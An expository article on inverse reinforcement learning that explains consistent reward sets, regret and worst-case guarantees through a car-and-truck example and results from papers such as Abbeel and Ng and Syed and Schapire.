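# Worst-Case Guarantees over Every Reward Consistent with Demonstrations

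## Unknown rewards and the form of a worst-case guarantee

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent, usually a person carrying out a task, wants from what it does. The result is a reward function, which scores situations or actions by how good they are. Researchers use IRL to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down, and to study the motives of people and animals. Both uses are difficult because many different reward functions fit the same behavior. For example, a driver who keeps off the grass verge may find it slightly bumpy or may dread it, and hours of ordinary driving would look the same either way.

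One response is to pick a single reward function that fits the demonstrations and act on it. A more cautious response is to look for behavior that does well enough under every reward function that fits, or nearly all of them, and to prove that it does. Such a proof is a worst-case guarantee. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) seeks a way of acting that collects high reward under any reward function consistent with what the learner knows.

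### A car behind a truck

Most of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each state after a given action, a rule for where the agent starts, a discount factor and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a car is in the right lane behind a slow truck. It can be in one of three states: behind the truck, in the clear left lane, or on the grass verge. At each step the driver picks one of the three places, and the car is there at the next step. A more realistic model would let moves fail. In a grid test in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), each action had a 30% chance of failing and producing a random move instead.

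A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The driver's policy could be to move left at once and stay there, to follow the truck forever, or to drive along the grass verge.

The return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from the next one onward adds up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

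What should the reward function for driving be? Abbeel and Ng, both able to drive, did not believe they could write one down with confidence. They found it easy to list what matters (following distance, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane) and hard to say exactly how much each thing matters against the others. So they assumed a linear reward. The designer supplies the features, which are known measurements φ(s) of each state s, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights w:

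R(s) = w · φ(s)

Two features are enough for the car. "Speed" is 1 when the car moves freely and 0 behind the truck, and "grass" is 1 on the verge and 0 elsewhere. Now substitute the linear reward into the definition of return, where E stands for the average over chance and the sum runs over time steps t:

return of π = E( Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ) = E( Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ) = w · E( Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ) = w · μ(π)

The weights are the same at every step and in every run, so they can be factored out of both the sum and the average. This leaves μ(π), a list of each feature's expected discounted total under the policy π. Researchers call these numbers feature expectations. Syed and Schapire admit in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the name is a somewhat misleading abbreviation, since the quantity is also cumulative and discounted.

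For a driver with weight 0.6 on speed and −0.4 on grass, the arithmetic is short.

| Policy | Speed total | Grass total | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake on the left | 9 | 0 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 |
| Follow the truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive on the verge | 9 | 9 | 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 9 = 1.8 |

The two middle columns depend only on the road and the policy, so anyone can compute them without knowing the driver's reward. Only w is unknown, and return is linear in w, which is why many of the proofs in this field are short.

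Linearity is also less of a restriction than it looks. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a designer can give every state-action pair its own feature, which makes any reward function over those pairs linear in the features. The feature expectations are then discounted counts of the policy's visits to each pair. This list of counts is known as an occupancy measure. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses it to split return into a part that does not involve the reward and a part that is linear in it. The drawback of using a feature for every pair is that the weight vector is as long as the list of pairs, so there is more to learn.

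### Many rewards for one behavior

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave IRL its first formal treatment in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The main difficulty they found was "degeneracy", meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

In the car example, suppose the driver overtakes on the left and an observer assumes that the driver is acting optimally. Overtaking does at least as well as following the truck only if the weight on speed is zero or more, and at least as well as driving on the verge only if the weight on grass is zero or less. The observer can infer nothing else about the weights. A driver in a hurry who barely minds grass, with weights of 0.9 on speed and −0.1 on grass, would overtake. So would an unhurried driver who strongly dislikes grass, with weights of 0.1 and −0.9. Weights of 0 and 0 are also consistent with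 overtaking, because every policy then has a return of 0 and is therefore optimal. For the same reason, they would have been equally consistent with driving on the grass.

More demonstrations in the same environment would not identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that it remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behavior, an observation they trace to Russell in 1998.

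Some of this surplus is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the ranking of policies. Less obviously, neither does potential shaping, in which the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any route the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change.

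The difference between the hurried driver and the placid one matters if roadworks close the left lane, leaving only the choice of following the truck or using the verge. For the hurried driver, the verge then returns 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 and following the truck returns 0. For the placid driver, the verge returns −7.2. The two reward functions fit the same demonstration but lead to opposite behavior on the altered road. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from this problem of deciding which policy to deploy without further information.

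Everything inferred about the driver also depends on a behavior model, which is an assumption about how rewards relate to actions. The simplest model assumes that the driver acts optimally, and others allow for near-optimal or noisy choices. The consistent reward set, which many papers call the feasible set, contains every reward function that could explain the demonstrations under a given behavior model.

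### Regret

To compare policies when the reward is unknown, one needs a measure of how badly a policy does if a particular reward turns out to be the true one. The usual choice is regret, the best achievable return under a reward minus the return of the policy in question under that same reward:

regret(r, π) = (highest return any policy achieves under r) − (return of π under r)

With weights 0.6 and −0.4 on the open road, driving on the verge has a regret of 5.4 − 1.8 = 3.6, and overtaking has a regret of 0. Regret is never negative, and is zero exactly when the policy achieves the best return. Brown and Niekum (2017) call regret the "expected value difference" in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) call it the "suboptimality gap" in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*.

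The scale of regret is arbitrary, because doubling the reward weights doubles the regret without changing the driver's behavior. If the set of candidate rewards contained every positive multiple of its members, any policy with some regret under one of them would have unlimited regret in the worst case. Researchers therefore fix a scale. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, and they note that this excludes only the all-zero reward, since every other reward can be rescaled to fit. Abbeel and Ng let the sum be at most 1, as the car example does from here on. This keeps the all-zero reward in the set. That reward is a problem for anyone who wants IRL to return a single meaningful answer, but it can't increase the worst-case regret, because every policy has zero regret under it.

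### What the guarantee states

With a set of candidate rewards and a loss in hand, nearly every result in this field takes one form:

There is an x such that, for every reward r in the set R, loss(r, x) ≤ threshold.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses a general version of this scheme with four parts: the set R, the chosen object x, the loss, and the environment in which the loss is measured.

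The guarantee needs a single x that works for every reward. Guaranteeing only that each reward has some good x would be almost empty, because each reward has its own best policy. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with a weaker guarantee of this kind, producing a collection of policies in which, for any weights, at least one does nearly as well as the expert, the demonstrator whose reward is unknown. It then blends the collection into a single policy that does nearly as well as the expert under all weights.

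Usually x is a policy, but it could also be a reward function for later use, or a number, such as an estimate of how strongly a person prefers one way of driving to another.

R can also be built without demonstrations, from limits that an expert states in advance and answers to direct questions about rewards, as in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012). A larger R is safer because it is more likely to contain the true reward, but it makes a low threshold harder to reach.

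Which policy is best can depend on the choice of loss. On the closed road, following the truck returns 0 under every consistent reward, while taking the verge can return anything from −9 to 9. If the loss is low return, following the truck is best. It is the maxmin policy, meaning that its lowest return over the set is as high as possible. Its regret can still reach 9, for a driver who cares only about speed. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between truck and verge has a regret of at most 4.5. No policy on that road has a lower maximum regret, so the coin toss is a minimax-regret policy. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it penalizes a policy under a reward only if another policy would have done better under that reward. When there is an expert to compare with, the loss can instead be the shortfall from the expert's return, as in Abbeel and Ng's result.

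The best possible guarantee also depends on the environment. On the open road, overtaking has zero regret under every consistent reward, which is the strongest guarantee possible. On the closed road, no policy can guarantee a regret below 4.5, even though the demonstrations and the set of consistent rewards are the same. This is because the best policy on the closed road depends on how speed trades off against grass, which doesn't matter on the open road.

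Whether 4.5 is good enough is a separate decision. Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the bound on its loss is too high, the robot could ask for more demonstrations until the bound is low enough. Lazzati and Metelli note more generally that even the best x may miss the threshold, and that the options are then to gather more information or to settle for something weaker than a worst-case guarantee.

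The step from "every reward in R" to the one reward that matters takes a single line:

loss(true reward, x) ≤ (largest loss(r, x) over all r in R) ≤ threshold

The first inequality holds because the true reward is in R. If it lies outside R, the derivation gives no guarantee. Imagine a driver with weights 0.5 and 0.5, who enjoys driving on grass but did not know that the car could manage it. This driver overtakes like the others, so the observer computes the same consistent set and concludes that overtaking has zero regret. The actual regret is 4.5, because driving on the verge would have returned 9. The calculation is correct, but the false assumption of optimal behavior removed the true reward from the set. Kim and colleagues, who learn from several imperfect demonstrators, formalize this condition by assuming that the stated limits on how far each demonstrator falls short do not exclude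 any of the rewards they aim to recover.

So far, a person has had the unknown goals, and a machine has had to act well on that person's behalf. We can also reverse the roles, so that the demonstrations are an AI system's observed behavior and R contains every goal the AI might have given that behavior. Could anyone then prove that all of those goals would lead to acceptable behavior in deployment, without finding out which one the AI has?

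## Which rewards are consistent with the demonstrations

Whether the unknown goals belong to a person or to an AI, a proof about every reward in R needs an exact description of R. Demonstrations help by ruling out rewards under which the demonstrator should have acted differently. If the expert acts optimally, no other policy π collects a higher return. With a linear reward, this gives one inequality for each policy:

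w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(π)

Here μ_E is the expert's feature expectations. The weights that satisfy one such inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The consistent reward set is the intersection of all these half-spaces.

For the car, they reduce to the two conditions already found, w_speed ≥ 0 and w_grass ≤ 0.

Comparing the expert with every policy soon becomes impractical as tasks grow. The car example has 27 deterministic policies, because the driver picks one of three places to go from each of three places, but a task with 100 states and five actions has 5¹⁰⁰. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterized the set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, using inequalities that compare the policy only with one-step changes to it. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive these inequalities from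 the Bellman optimality condition, under which a policy is optimal exactly when, from every state, taking a different action once and then following the policy does no better.

Let V(s) be the return from state s onward, counting the reward in s itself, for a driver who always moves to the left lane next. With γ = 0.9:

- V(left) = 10 × w_speed
- V(truck) = 9 × w_speed
- V(verge) = 10 × w_speed + w_grass

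Moving left is the best choice if V(left) is at least as high as the other two values, which again requires w_speed ≥ 0 and w_grass ≤ 0. V is linear in the reward, so each of these conditions defines a half-space too. Each pair of a state and a rejected action gives one condition, so the task with 100 states has 400.

### Imperfect experts and stated preferences

Real experts make mistakes. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that the expert's return is within ε of the best possible:

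w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(π) − ε, for every policy π

This moves each boundary outward. With ε = 0.9, the car's constraints become w_speed ≥ −0.1 and w_grass ≤ 0.1. To test whether some weights belong to the set, *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* computes the best policy for those weights. If that policy's reward under those weights exceeds the expert's by more than ε, the weights are outside the set, and the policy gives the inequality they violate.

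A soft-optimal expert makes mistakes in a more regular way, taking better actions more often but every action sometimes. This turns out to reveal more about the reward than perfect behavior does. Lazzati and Metelli write out the consistent sets for both kinds of expert, assuming that the expert visits every state:

- Optimal expert: r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average V at the next state) + A(s, a), where A is zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any number up to zero for the others.
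- Soft-optimal expert: r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average V at the next state) + λ log π_E(a | s), where π_E(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and λ sets how random the expert is.

An optimal expert's choices show only that the rejected actions are no better, whereas a soft-optimal expert's action probabilities show how much worse the less likely actions are. For example, an action chosen with probability 0.1 must have a penalty of about 2.3λ. With 100 states and five actions, the set of consistent rewards has 500 dimensions for the optimal expert and 100 for the soft-optimal one. This reduction depends on the expert being soft-optimal and on the observer knowing λ.

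V remains free, and changing it is a form of potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this freedom survives "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can also change wherever the expert never goes. Shaping is harmless in the expert's environment. But the formulas above average V over the next states in that environment, so if actions lead to different states in deployment, the terms no longer cancel, and two rewards that fit the expert equally well can favor different policies.

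Stated preferences also become constraints. Lazzati and Metelli put them in the same framework as demonstrations, and the main cases look like this:

| Evidence | Rewards that remain |
|---|---|
| The expert is optimal | Expert's return equals the best return |
| The expert is within ε of optimal | Expert's return is at least the best return minus ε |
| The expert is soft-optimal | The expert's action probabilities are the soft-optimal ones |
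| Someone prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 | Return of 2 is at least the return of 1 |
| Someone picks trajectory 1 over 2 with probability q | Return of 1 minus return of 2 equals log(q / (1 − q)) |

The last row uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which larger differences in return make choices more consistent. If a person picks the first of two trajectories 75% of the time, its return must be higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Comparisons between policies work the same way, but use expected returns.

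Each piece of evidence gives a set of consistent rewards, and the true reward must lie in all of these sets, so the observer takes their intersection. Suppose the driver says that following the truck is better than using the verge. This adds the constraint w_speed + w_grass ≤ 0. On the road with the left lane closed, following the truck then has zero regret under every remaining reward, whereas before no policy could guarantee regret below 4.5.

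The set of consistent rewards is an intersection, so new evidence can only shrink it or leave it unchanged. A second driver who also overtakes adds nothing. A worse driver can be more useful. If a driver with the same reward drives on the verge of the open road and is known to lose at most 0.9 by doing so, the weight on grass must be at least −0.1. Driving on the verge of the closed road then has a regret of at most 0.9. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) examines this effect for imperfect experts observed alongside an optimal one. In some problems the extra experts leave the set unchanged. In a two-state example, the set shrinks when the imperfect expert behaves completely differently from the optimal one.

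### Fixing the scale

With an optimal expert and no limit on the scale of rewards, a policy's worst-case regret is either zero or infinite. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which it is infinite for every policy, so it gives no basis for choosing among them.

An agent starts in state s₀ and has three actions. In the training environment, action a₁ leads to state s₁ and the other actions lead elsewhere, and the agent then stays where it lands. The expert picks a₁. In the new environment, a₁ keeps the agent at s₀, while the other actions still take it away to states other than s₁. Now consider two rewards, each with a positive number k that can be as large as one likes:

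- "Leaving pays" gives 0 for every action at s₀ and k per step everywhere else. In training all three actions are equally good, so the expert's choice is optimal. In the new environment, always picking a₁ earns nothing, while leaving earns k per step from the next step on, or 9k in total when γ = 0.9.
- "Action a₁ pays" gives k for taking a₁ at s₀, k per step in s₁, and 0 elsewhere. In training a₁ is the best action. In the new environment, always picking a₁ earns 10k and leaving at once earns 0.

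Always picking a₁ has a regret of 9k if leaving is rewarded, and leaving at once has a regret of 10k if a₁ is rewarded. If a₁ is rewarded, tossing a coin at the start to choose between them has a regret of 5k, and any other mixture that sometimes leaves has a regret of some fixed fraction of 10k. All of these regrets grow without limit as k grows. If these were the only two rewards and k could be at most 1, the worst-case regrets would be 9 for always picking a₁, 10 for leaving at once and 5 for the coin toss, so the coin toss would be the best of the three.

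*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* lets each weight range from −1 to 1, which puts the weights in a hypercube, whereas Brown and Niekum limit the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the hypercube, all the weights can be large at once, so with 25 features their absolute values can add up to 25.

By choosing these limits and the units of the features, the designer decides how strong one preference can be relative to another, which the demonstrations do not show. Suppose the designer of the car example counts the wheels on the grass, so that the grass feature is 4 on the verge instead of 1. The road, the driver and the demonstration are the same, and the absolute values of the weights still sum to at most 1. But the strongest dislike of grass in the set is now four times as strong as before, while the strongest liking for speed has not changed. On the closed road, the verge can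 now return anything from −36 to 9. The minimax-regret policy, which used to choose between truck and verge with equal probability, now takes the verge only one time in five, and its worst-case regret is 7.2.

Methods that average over rewards face another bias, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of the hypercube than others. Lazzati and Metelli work out a case with two states and two actions in each. In state 1, an agent can stay or move to state 2. In state 2, both actions stay there but give different rewards. An even split among the four deterministic policies would give each a quarter of the hypercube's volume of 16. As γ approaches 1, staying in state 1 and preferring the first action in state 2 is optimal on a volume of only 8/3, or one sixth of the total, while moving to state 2 and taking the first action there is optimal on one third. Moving is optimal more often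 because the agent can choose the better of two rewards in state 2, while staying in state 1 offers only one.

Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the returns and the penalties for deviating instead of the rewards. Every deterministic policy then gets the same volume in the training environment, but the volumes may differ in a new one. A worst-case guarantee depends only on the most damaging reward in the set, so volume does not affect it.

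### Choosing ε

A tolerance is meaningful only if the scale of the weights is fixed. For the grass-loving driver with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, overtaking has a regret of 4.5. Shrinking both weights to 0.05 reduces the regret to 0.45. With ε = 0.5, the smaller weights are in the consistent set and the original ones are not, although both describe the same preferences. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* proves more generally that weights satisfying a looser tolerance ε + η also satisfy ε after multiplication by ε / (ε + η).

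If ε is too small, the set may exclude the true reward. The set includes the grass-loving driver at full scale only if ε is at least 4.5. But a larger ε weakens the guarantee the observer can give. On the open road, the worst-case regret of overtaking equals ε, for ε up to 9. At ε = 9, every allowed pair of weights is consistent, so the observer learns nothing from the demonstration.

The choice can also change which policy looks best. In an example from *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, an expert takes the top of two routes. The top route returns 100 under one reward and 70 under another, and the bottom route returns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent, because the expert falls only 20 short of the better route under the second. The maxmin policy is the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70. Suppose the true reward can also be any weighted average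 of the two. For ε up to 20, the top route then guarantees 90 − ε. At ε = 0 it always returns at least as much as the bottom route, so the only reason to depart from the expert in this example is doubt about the expert's skill.

The demonstrations do not determine the right ε. In the paper's gridworld experiments, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and each square of familiar terrain carries a penalty of at most 0.5. The tolerance ε is 0.5, about the penalty for crossing one bad square.

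Finite data is another reason to widen the constraints. The inequalities use the expert's exact feature expectations, but an observer has only a sample of trajectories. If each estimated feature expectation is within 0.1 of the true one, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the estimated return is off by at most 0.1, so adding 0.1 to ε keeps the true reward in the set. The error bound usually holds only with high probability. Some algorithms instead guarantee that the estimated and true sets are close in Hausdorff distance. As *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) explains, this means that each plausible reward has a good approximation in the estimated set, and each reward in the estimated set has a good approximation among the plausible ones. The true reward may still lie just outside the estimated set, so a worst-case guarantee still needs a margin.

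### Learning from experts who are all imperfect

Kim and colleagues study what several demonstrators can reveal about the reward when none of them is optimal. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit ε_k on its regret under the true reward. The consistent set contains every reward under which each demonstrator's regret is within its limit. The method needs no model of how or why a demonstrator goes wrong.

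Rewards here are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, so regret lies between 0 and 1. A linear program describes the set of consistent rewards with a manageable number of inequalities. For a given reward r, its constraints require a number v(s) for each state s that is at least r(s, a) plus γ times the average v at the next state, for every action a. These numbers give an upper bound on the best possible return. The reward is in the set if some choice of v puts this bound within ε_k of demonstrator k's return for every k.

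A new demonstrator shrinks the set of consistent rewards exactly when the demonstrator's regret under some reward in the set exceeds the declared limit. One reward in the set gives the same positive value to every state-action pair earlier demonstrators visited and zero to all others. It stays in the set at least until someone visits a new pair, because all the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it. If they visited 100 pairs, each with reward 1/100, and a new demonstrator spends half the time on other pairs, that demonstrator's regret under this reward is 0.5 / 100 = 0.005. A declared limit below 0.005 would rule the reward out.

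Kim and colleagues then bound the largest regret that the truly optimal policy has under any reward left in the set. If that regret is small, the policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward.

The closeness bound applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. Under every reward consistent with the demonstrations, a mixture's regret is at most the average of the demonstrators' declared limits, weighted as in the mixture. No reward exceeds 1, so replacing the mixture with the optimal policy changes the return by at most the total difference between their visit frequencies. The bound is the smallest sum of these two amounts over all mixtures. A mixture with an average limit of 0.05 and a total difference of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.15.

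The coverage bound does not require any demonstrator to be close to optimal. A reward is bad if the optimal policy has a regret above δ under it. Suppose that for a given bad reward there is also a good reward, under which the optimal policy is best and some demonstrator's regret is within δ of the declared limit. If switching from the good reward to the bad one raises the optimal policy's return more than this demonstrator's, the demonstrator's regret rises above the limit, and the set excludes the bad reward. If every bad reward is excluded in this way, the largest remaining regret is at most δ, and finitely many demonstrators can be enough to achieve this.

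Both results need limits loose enough to keep the target rewards in the set. The coverage bound also needs the limits to be nearly tight, since loose limits rule out few rewards. Both results involve an optimal policy that nobody has demonstrated, so an observer generally can't compute either result from the data. They describe when the method works but don't certify a particular set of rewards.

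The first experiment uses a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. The optimal policy acts correctly at every portal. In one case, demonstrator k acts optimally at the first k portals, so each new demonstrator is better than the last. In the other, each demonstrator acts optimally at only one portal, so adding demonstrators improves only their joint coverage. Kim and colleagues pick the reward from the consistent set under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy. They compare it with maximum entropy IRL, which fits a single reward to all the data under a noisy-choice model. The table shows the regret of the policy that is optimal under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

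| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Consistent set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Consistent set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The bottom two rows are the better test, because the twentieth demonstrator in the "increasingly skilled" case is optimal. Maximum entropy IRL barely improves in those rows, since it rewards whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

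However, these scores describe the selected reward, not the worst one in the set. The experiment uses ε = 0.1 for every demonstrator. Regret can't exceed the largest single entry of the reward, so any reward that puts at most a tenth of its total on each state-action pair counts as consistent, whatever the demonstrations are. With 2,000 pairs, a great many rewards meet this condition.

The second experiment trains Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators can use only one tool correctly. The experiment tests whether the model scores a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. It does so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five, while the maximum entropy version averages 32.3%. At this size the method penalizes violations of the constraints instead of forbidding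 them, so the learned scores are not guaranteed to belong to the consistent set.

When nobody knows the demonstrators' limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and lowering them while watching performance on validation data. This may find a useful reward, but it can't show that the true reward is still in the set. Checking for an empty set would not detect even contradictory demonstrators, because a constant reward gives every policy zero regret and so satisfies any limits. Comparisons between demonstrators can rule out the constant reward. For example, if one demonstrator is known to beat another by at least 0.1, and the second beats a third by at least 0.2, every remaining reward must separate the best and worst policies by at least 0.3.

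## Matching or beating the expert under every reward

The constraints described so far rule out rewards only if the observer knows how close the expert is to optimal. A learner doesn't need to know this if it aims to do as well as the expert rather than as well as possible. The guarantee then holds even when the expert makes mistakes, although those mistakes lower the target.

Abbeel and Ng reach this target by matching feature expectations. Return is w · μ, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations differ slightly, so do the returns:

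|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the length of w is at most 1. A policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's therefore has a return within ε of the expert's under every allowed reward. For example, a learner who overtakes 99% of the time and takes the verge otherwise has totals of 9 for speed and 0.09 for grass, so its return is within 0.09 of the return of an expert who always overtakes. The learner never has to find the true weights, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents matching as a practical substitute for looking for them.

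One of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms, the projection method, works like this on the open road:

1. Start with any policy, such as following the truck, with totals (0, 0). The gap to the expert is (9, 0). Use the gap as reward weights and compute the best policy for them. Only speed counts, so the verge is as good as the left lane. Suppose the planner returns the verge, with totals (9, 9).
2. Find the point closest to the expert on the line through (0, 0) and (9, 9). It is (4.5, 4.5), which a coin toss between truck and verge achieves. The gap is now (4.5, −4.5), so the next reward favors speed and penalizes grass equally.
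3. The best policy for that reward is to overtake, with totals (9, 0). The gap is zero and the algorithm stops.

The first guess at the weights left out grass, but this did no harm because the algorithm uses the guesses only to generate policies. In general, the algorithm returns a mixture, which picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout.

The inequality also limits how far the learner can outperform the expert. Suppose the expert drives along the verge out of carelessness, and the true weights are 0.6 on speed and −0.4 on grass. The expert and a learner that matches the expert's totals both get a return of 1.8, although overtaking would return 5.4.

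### A game against the reward

Syed and Schapire remove this ceiling by looking for the policy that exceeds the expert by the largest margin under the least favorable reward. They change the assumptions slightly. Features can now range from −1 to 1, and the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. The designer therefore has to orient each feature so that more of it is better, for instance by replacing "grass" with its negative. The problem is then to find

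v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ]

where ψ is a mixture of deterministic policies. This is a two-player zero-sum game. The learner picks ψ, an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make ψ look worst beside the expert, and v* is the value of the game.

For any given ψ, the opponent can do no better than put all the weight on one feature, because a weighted average is never lower than its lowest term. The margin a policy guarantees is therefore its smallest advantage over the expert on any single feature. Suppose there are two features, the expert's totals are (4, 4), and the learner can copy the expert or use policy A or B:

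| Policy | Totals | Advantage over the expert | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| A | (6, 3) | (2, −1) | −1 |
| B | (3, 6) | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| Even mixture of A and B | (4.5, 4.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Neither A nor B is safe alone, since the true reward might depend only on the feature it neglects. The even mixture beats the expert by 0.5 under every allowed reward. Shifting the mixture toward A or B lowers its advantage over the expert on one of the two features, so v* = 0.5.

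### What v* measures

Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order of play makes no difference to the value of such a game:

v* = min over w of [ max over ψ of w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ]

The expression in brackets is the expert's regret under w, so v* is the smallest regret the expert has under any allowed reward. In the example, the first feature has weight w₁ and the second has weight 1 − w₁. Policy A then has a return of 3 + 3w₁, policy B has a return of 6 − 3w₁, and the expert has a return of 4. The expert's regret is 2 when only one feature matters and falls to 0.5 when both matter equally.

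Regret is never negative, so v* is never negative, and the learner can always at least match the expert. If the expert is optimal under even one allowed reward, no policy can beat it under that reward, so v* = 0. In the last section's terms, v* is the smallest tolerance ε at which at least some allowed weights are consistent with the expert's behavior.

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021) examine the opponent's side of the game in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, using costs instead of rewards. They prove that if the expert is optimal under the true cost function, the game's value is zero and the opponent's best choices are exactly the allowed cost functions that make the expert optimal. Finding the opponent's best choices is therefore a form of IRL.

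A positive v* therefore shows that the expert is making mistakes or that the designer's features are wrong. An expert with totals of (4, 4) might be giving up a little of both features for something nobody measured, such as a passenger's comfort. The even mixture would then beat the expert only on the features the designer chose.

The opponent can choose any non-negative weights that sum to 1, however the expert behaves. Demonstrations enter the formula only through μ_E, which sets the benchmark, and don't shrink the set of rewards. Maximizing the lowest return over a set that demonstrations have narrowed is a separate problem. An advantage of leaving the set unchanged is that the guarantee needs no model of the expert's behavior. Even if the expert is careless, confused or malicious, the learner does at least as well as the expert under the true reward, provided that reward is one of the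 allowed ones.

The disadvantage is that the guarantee is only relative. Subtracting both returns from the best possible one gives

learner's regret ≤ expert's regret − v*

and if the expert's regret is large and v* is small, the learner's regret can be large too.

The benchmark also has to come from the environment where the learner will act. Suppose the expert was recorded overtaking on the open road, but the learner drives on the road with the left lane closed. The learner can no longer copy the expert's policy, and its best option is again an even mixture of truck and verge. This mixture falls 4.5 short of the expert on both speed and "minus grass", so the value of this game is −4.5.

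### Solving the game by reweighting features

The game has one column for every deterministic policy, far too many to list in a large task. Syed and Schapire use a method that Freund and Schapire developed for games of this kind, called multiplicative weights. It never lists the policies and needs only a planner that finds the best policy for a given reward. With k features and T rounds, it works as follows:

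1. Give every feature a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, and compute the best policy for the resulting reward.
3. Compute that policy's feature expectations μ, and give each feature i the score g(i) = ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2) / 4. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 means that the policy is level with the expert on that feature.
4. Multiply each feature's weight by β raised to the power g(i), where β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T)) is a little below 1.
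5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T policies have been computed, and return the mixture that picks each of them with equal probability.

Features on which the learner is ahead lose weight faster, so the next policy concentrates on the features where the learner is behind. In the two-feature game with γ = 0.9, the weights start equal and A and B tie. If the planner returns A, the first feature scores 0.55 and the second 0.475, so the second gets the larger weight and the planner returns B next. B reverses the scores, which makes the weights equal again. If the planner breaks every tie the same way, the policies alternate, and after an even number of rounds the result is an equal mixture of A and B.

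The general proof is short. In each round the policy is the best one for the current weights, so its weighted advantage over the expert is at least v*, the smallest advantage a best policy can have as the weights vary. Freund and Schapire's analysis shows that the average of these advantages exceeds the final mixture's advantage on its worst feature by at most a small error, which shrinks in proportion to √(ln k / T). The final mixture therefore guarantees a margin of at least v* minus this error.

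The learner also has to estimate μ_E from m recorded trajectories. Syed and Schapire's theorem covers both sources of error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

return of ψ ≥ return of the expert + v* − ε

provided that

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2 (ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ 2 ln(2k / δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))²

where ε′ = ε / 3 if there are no other errors. Take 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Returns then lie between −10 and 10, so ε is 5% of the range. Since ε′(1 − γ) = 1/30, the formulas give:

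- T ≥ 4.5 × ln 10 × 900, or about 9,300 iterations
- m ≥ 2 × ln 400 × 900, or about 10,800 trajectories

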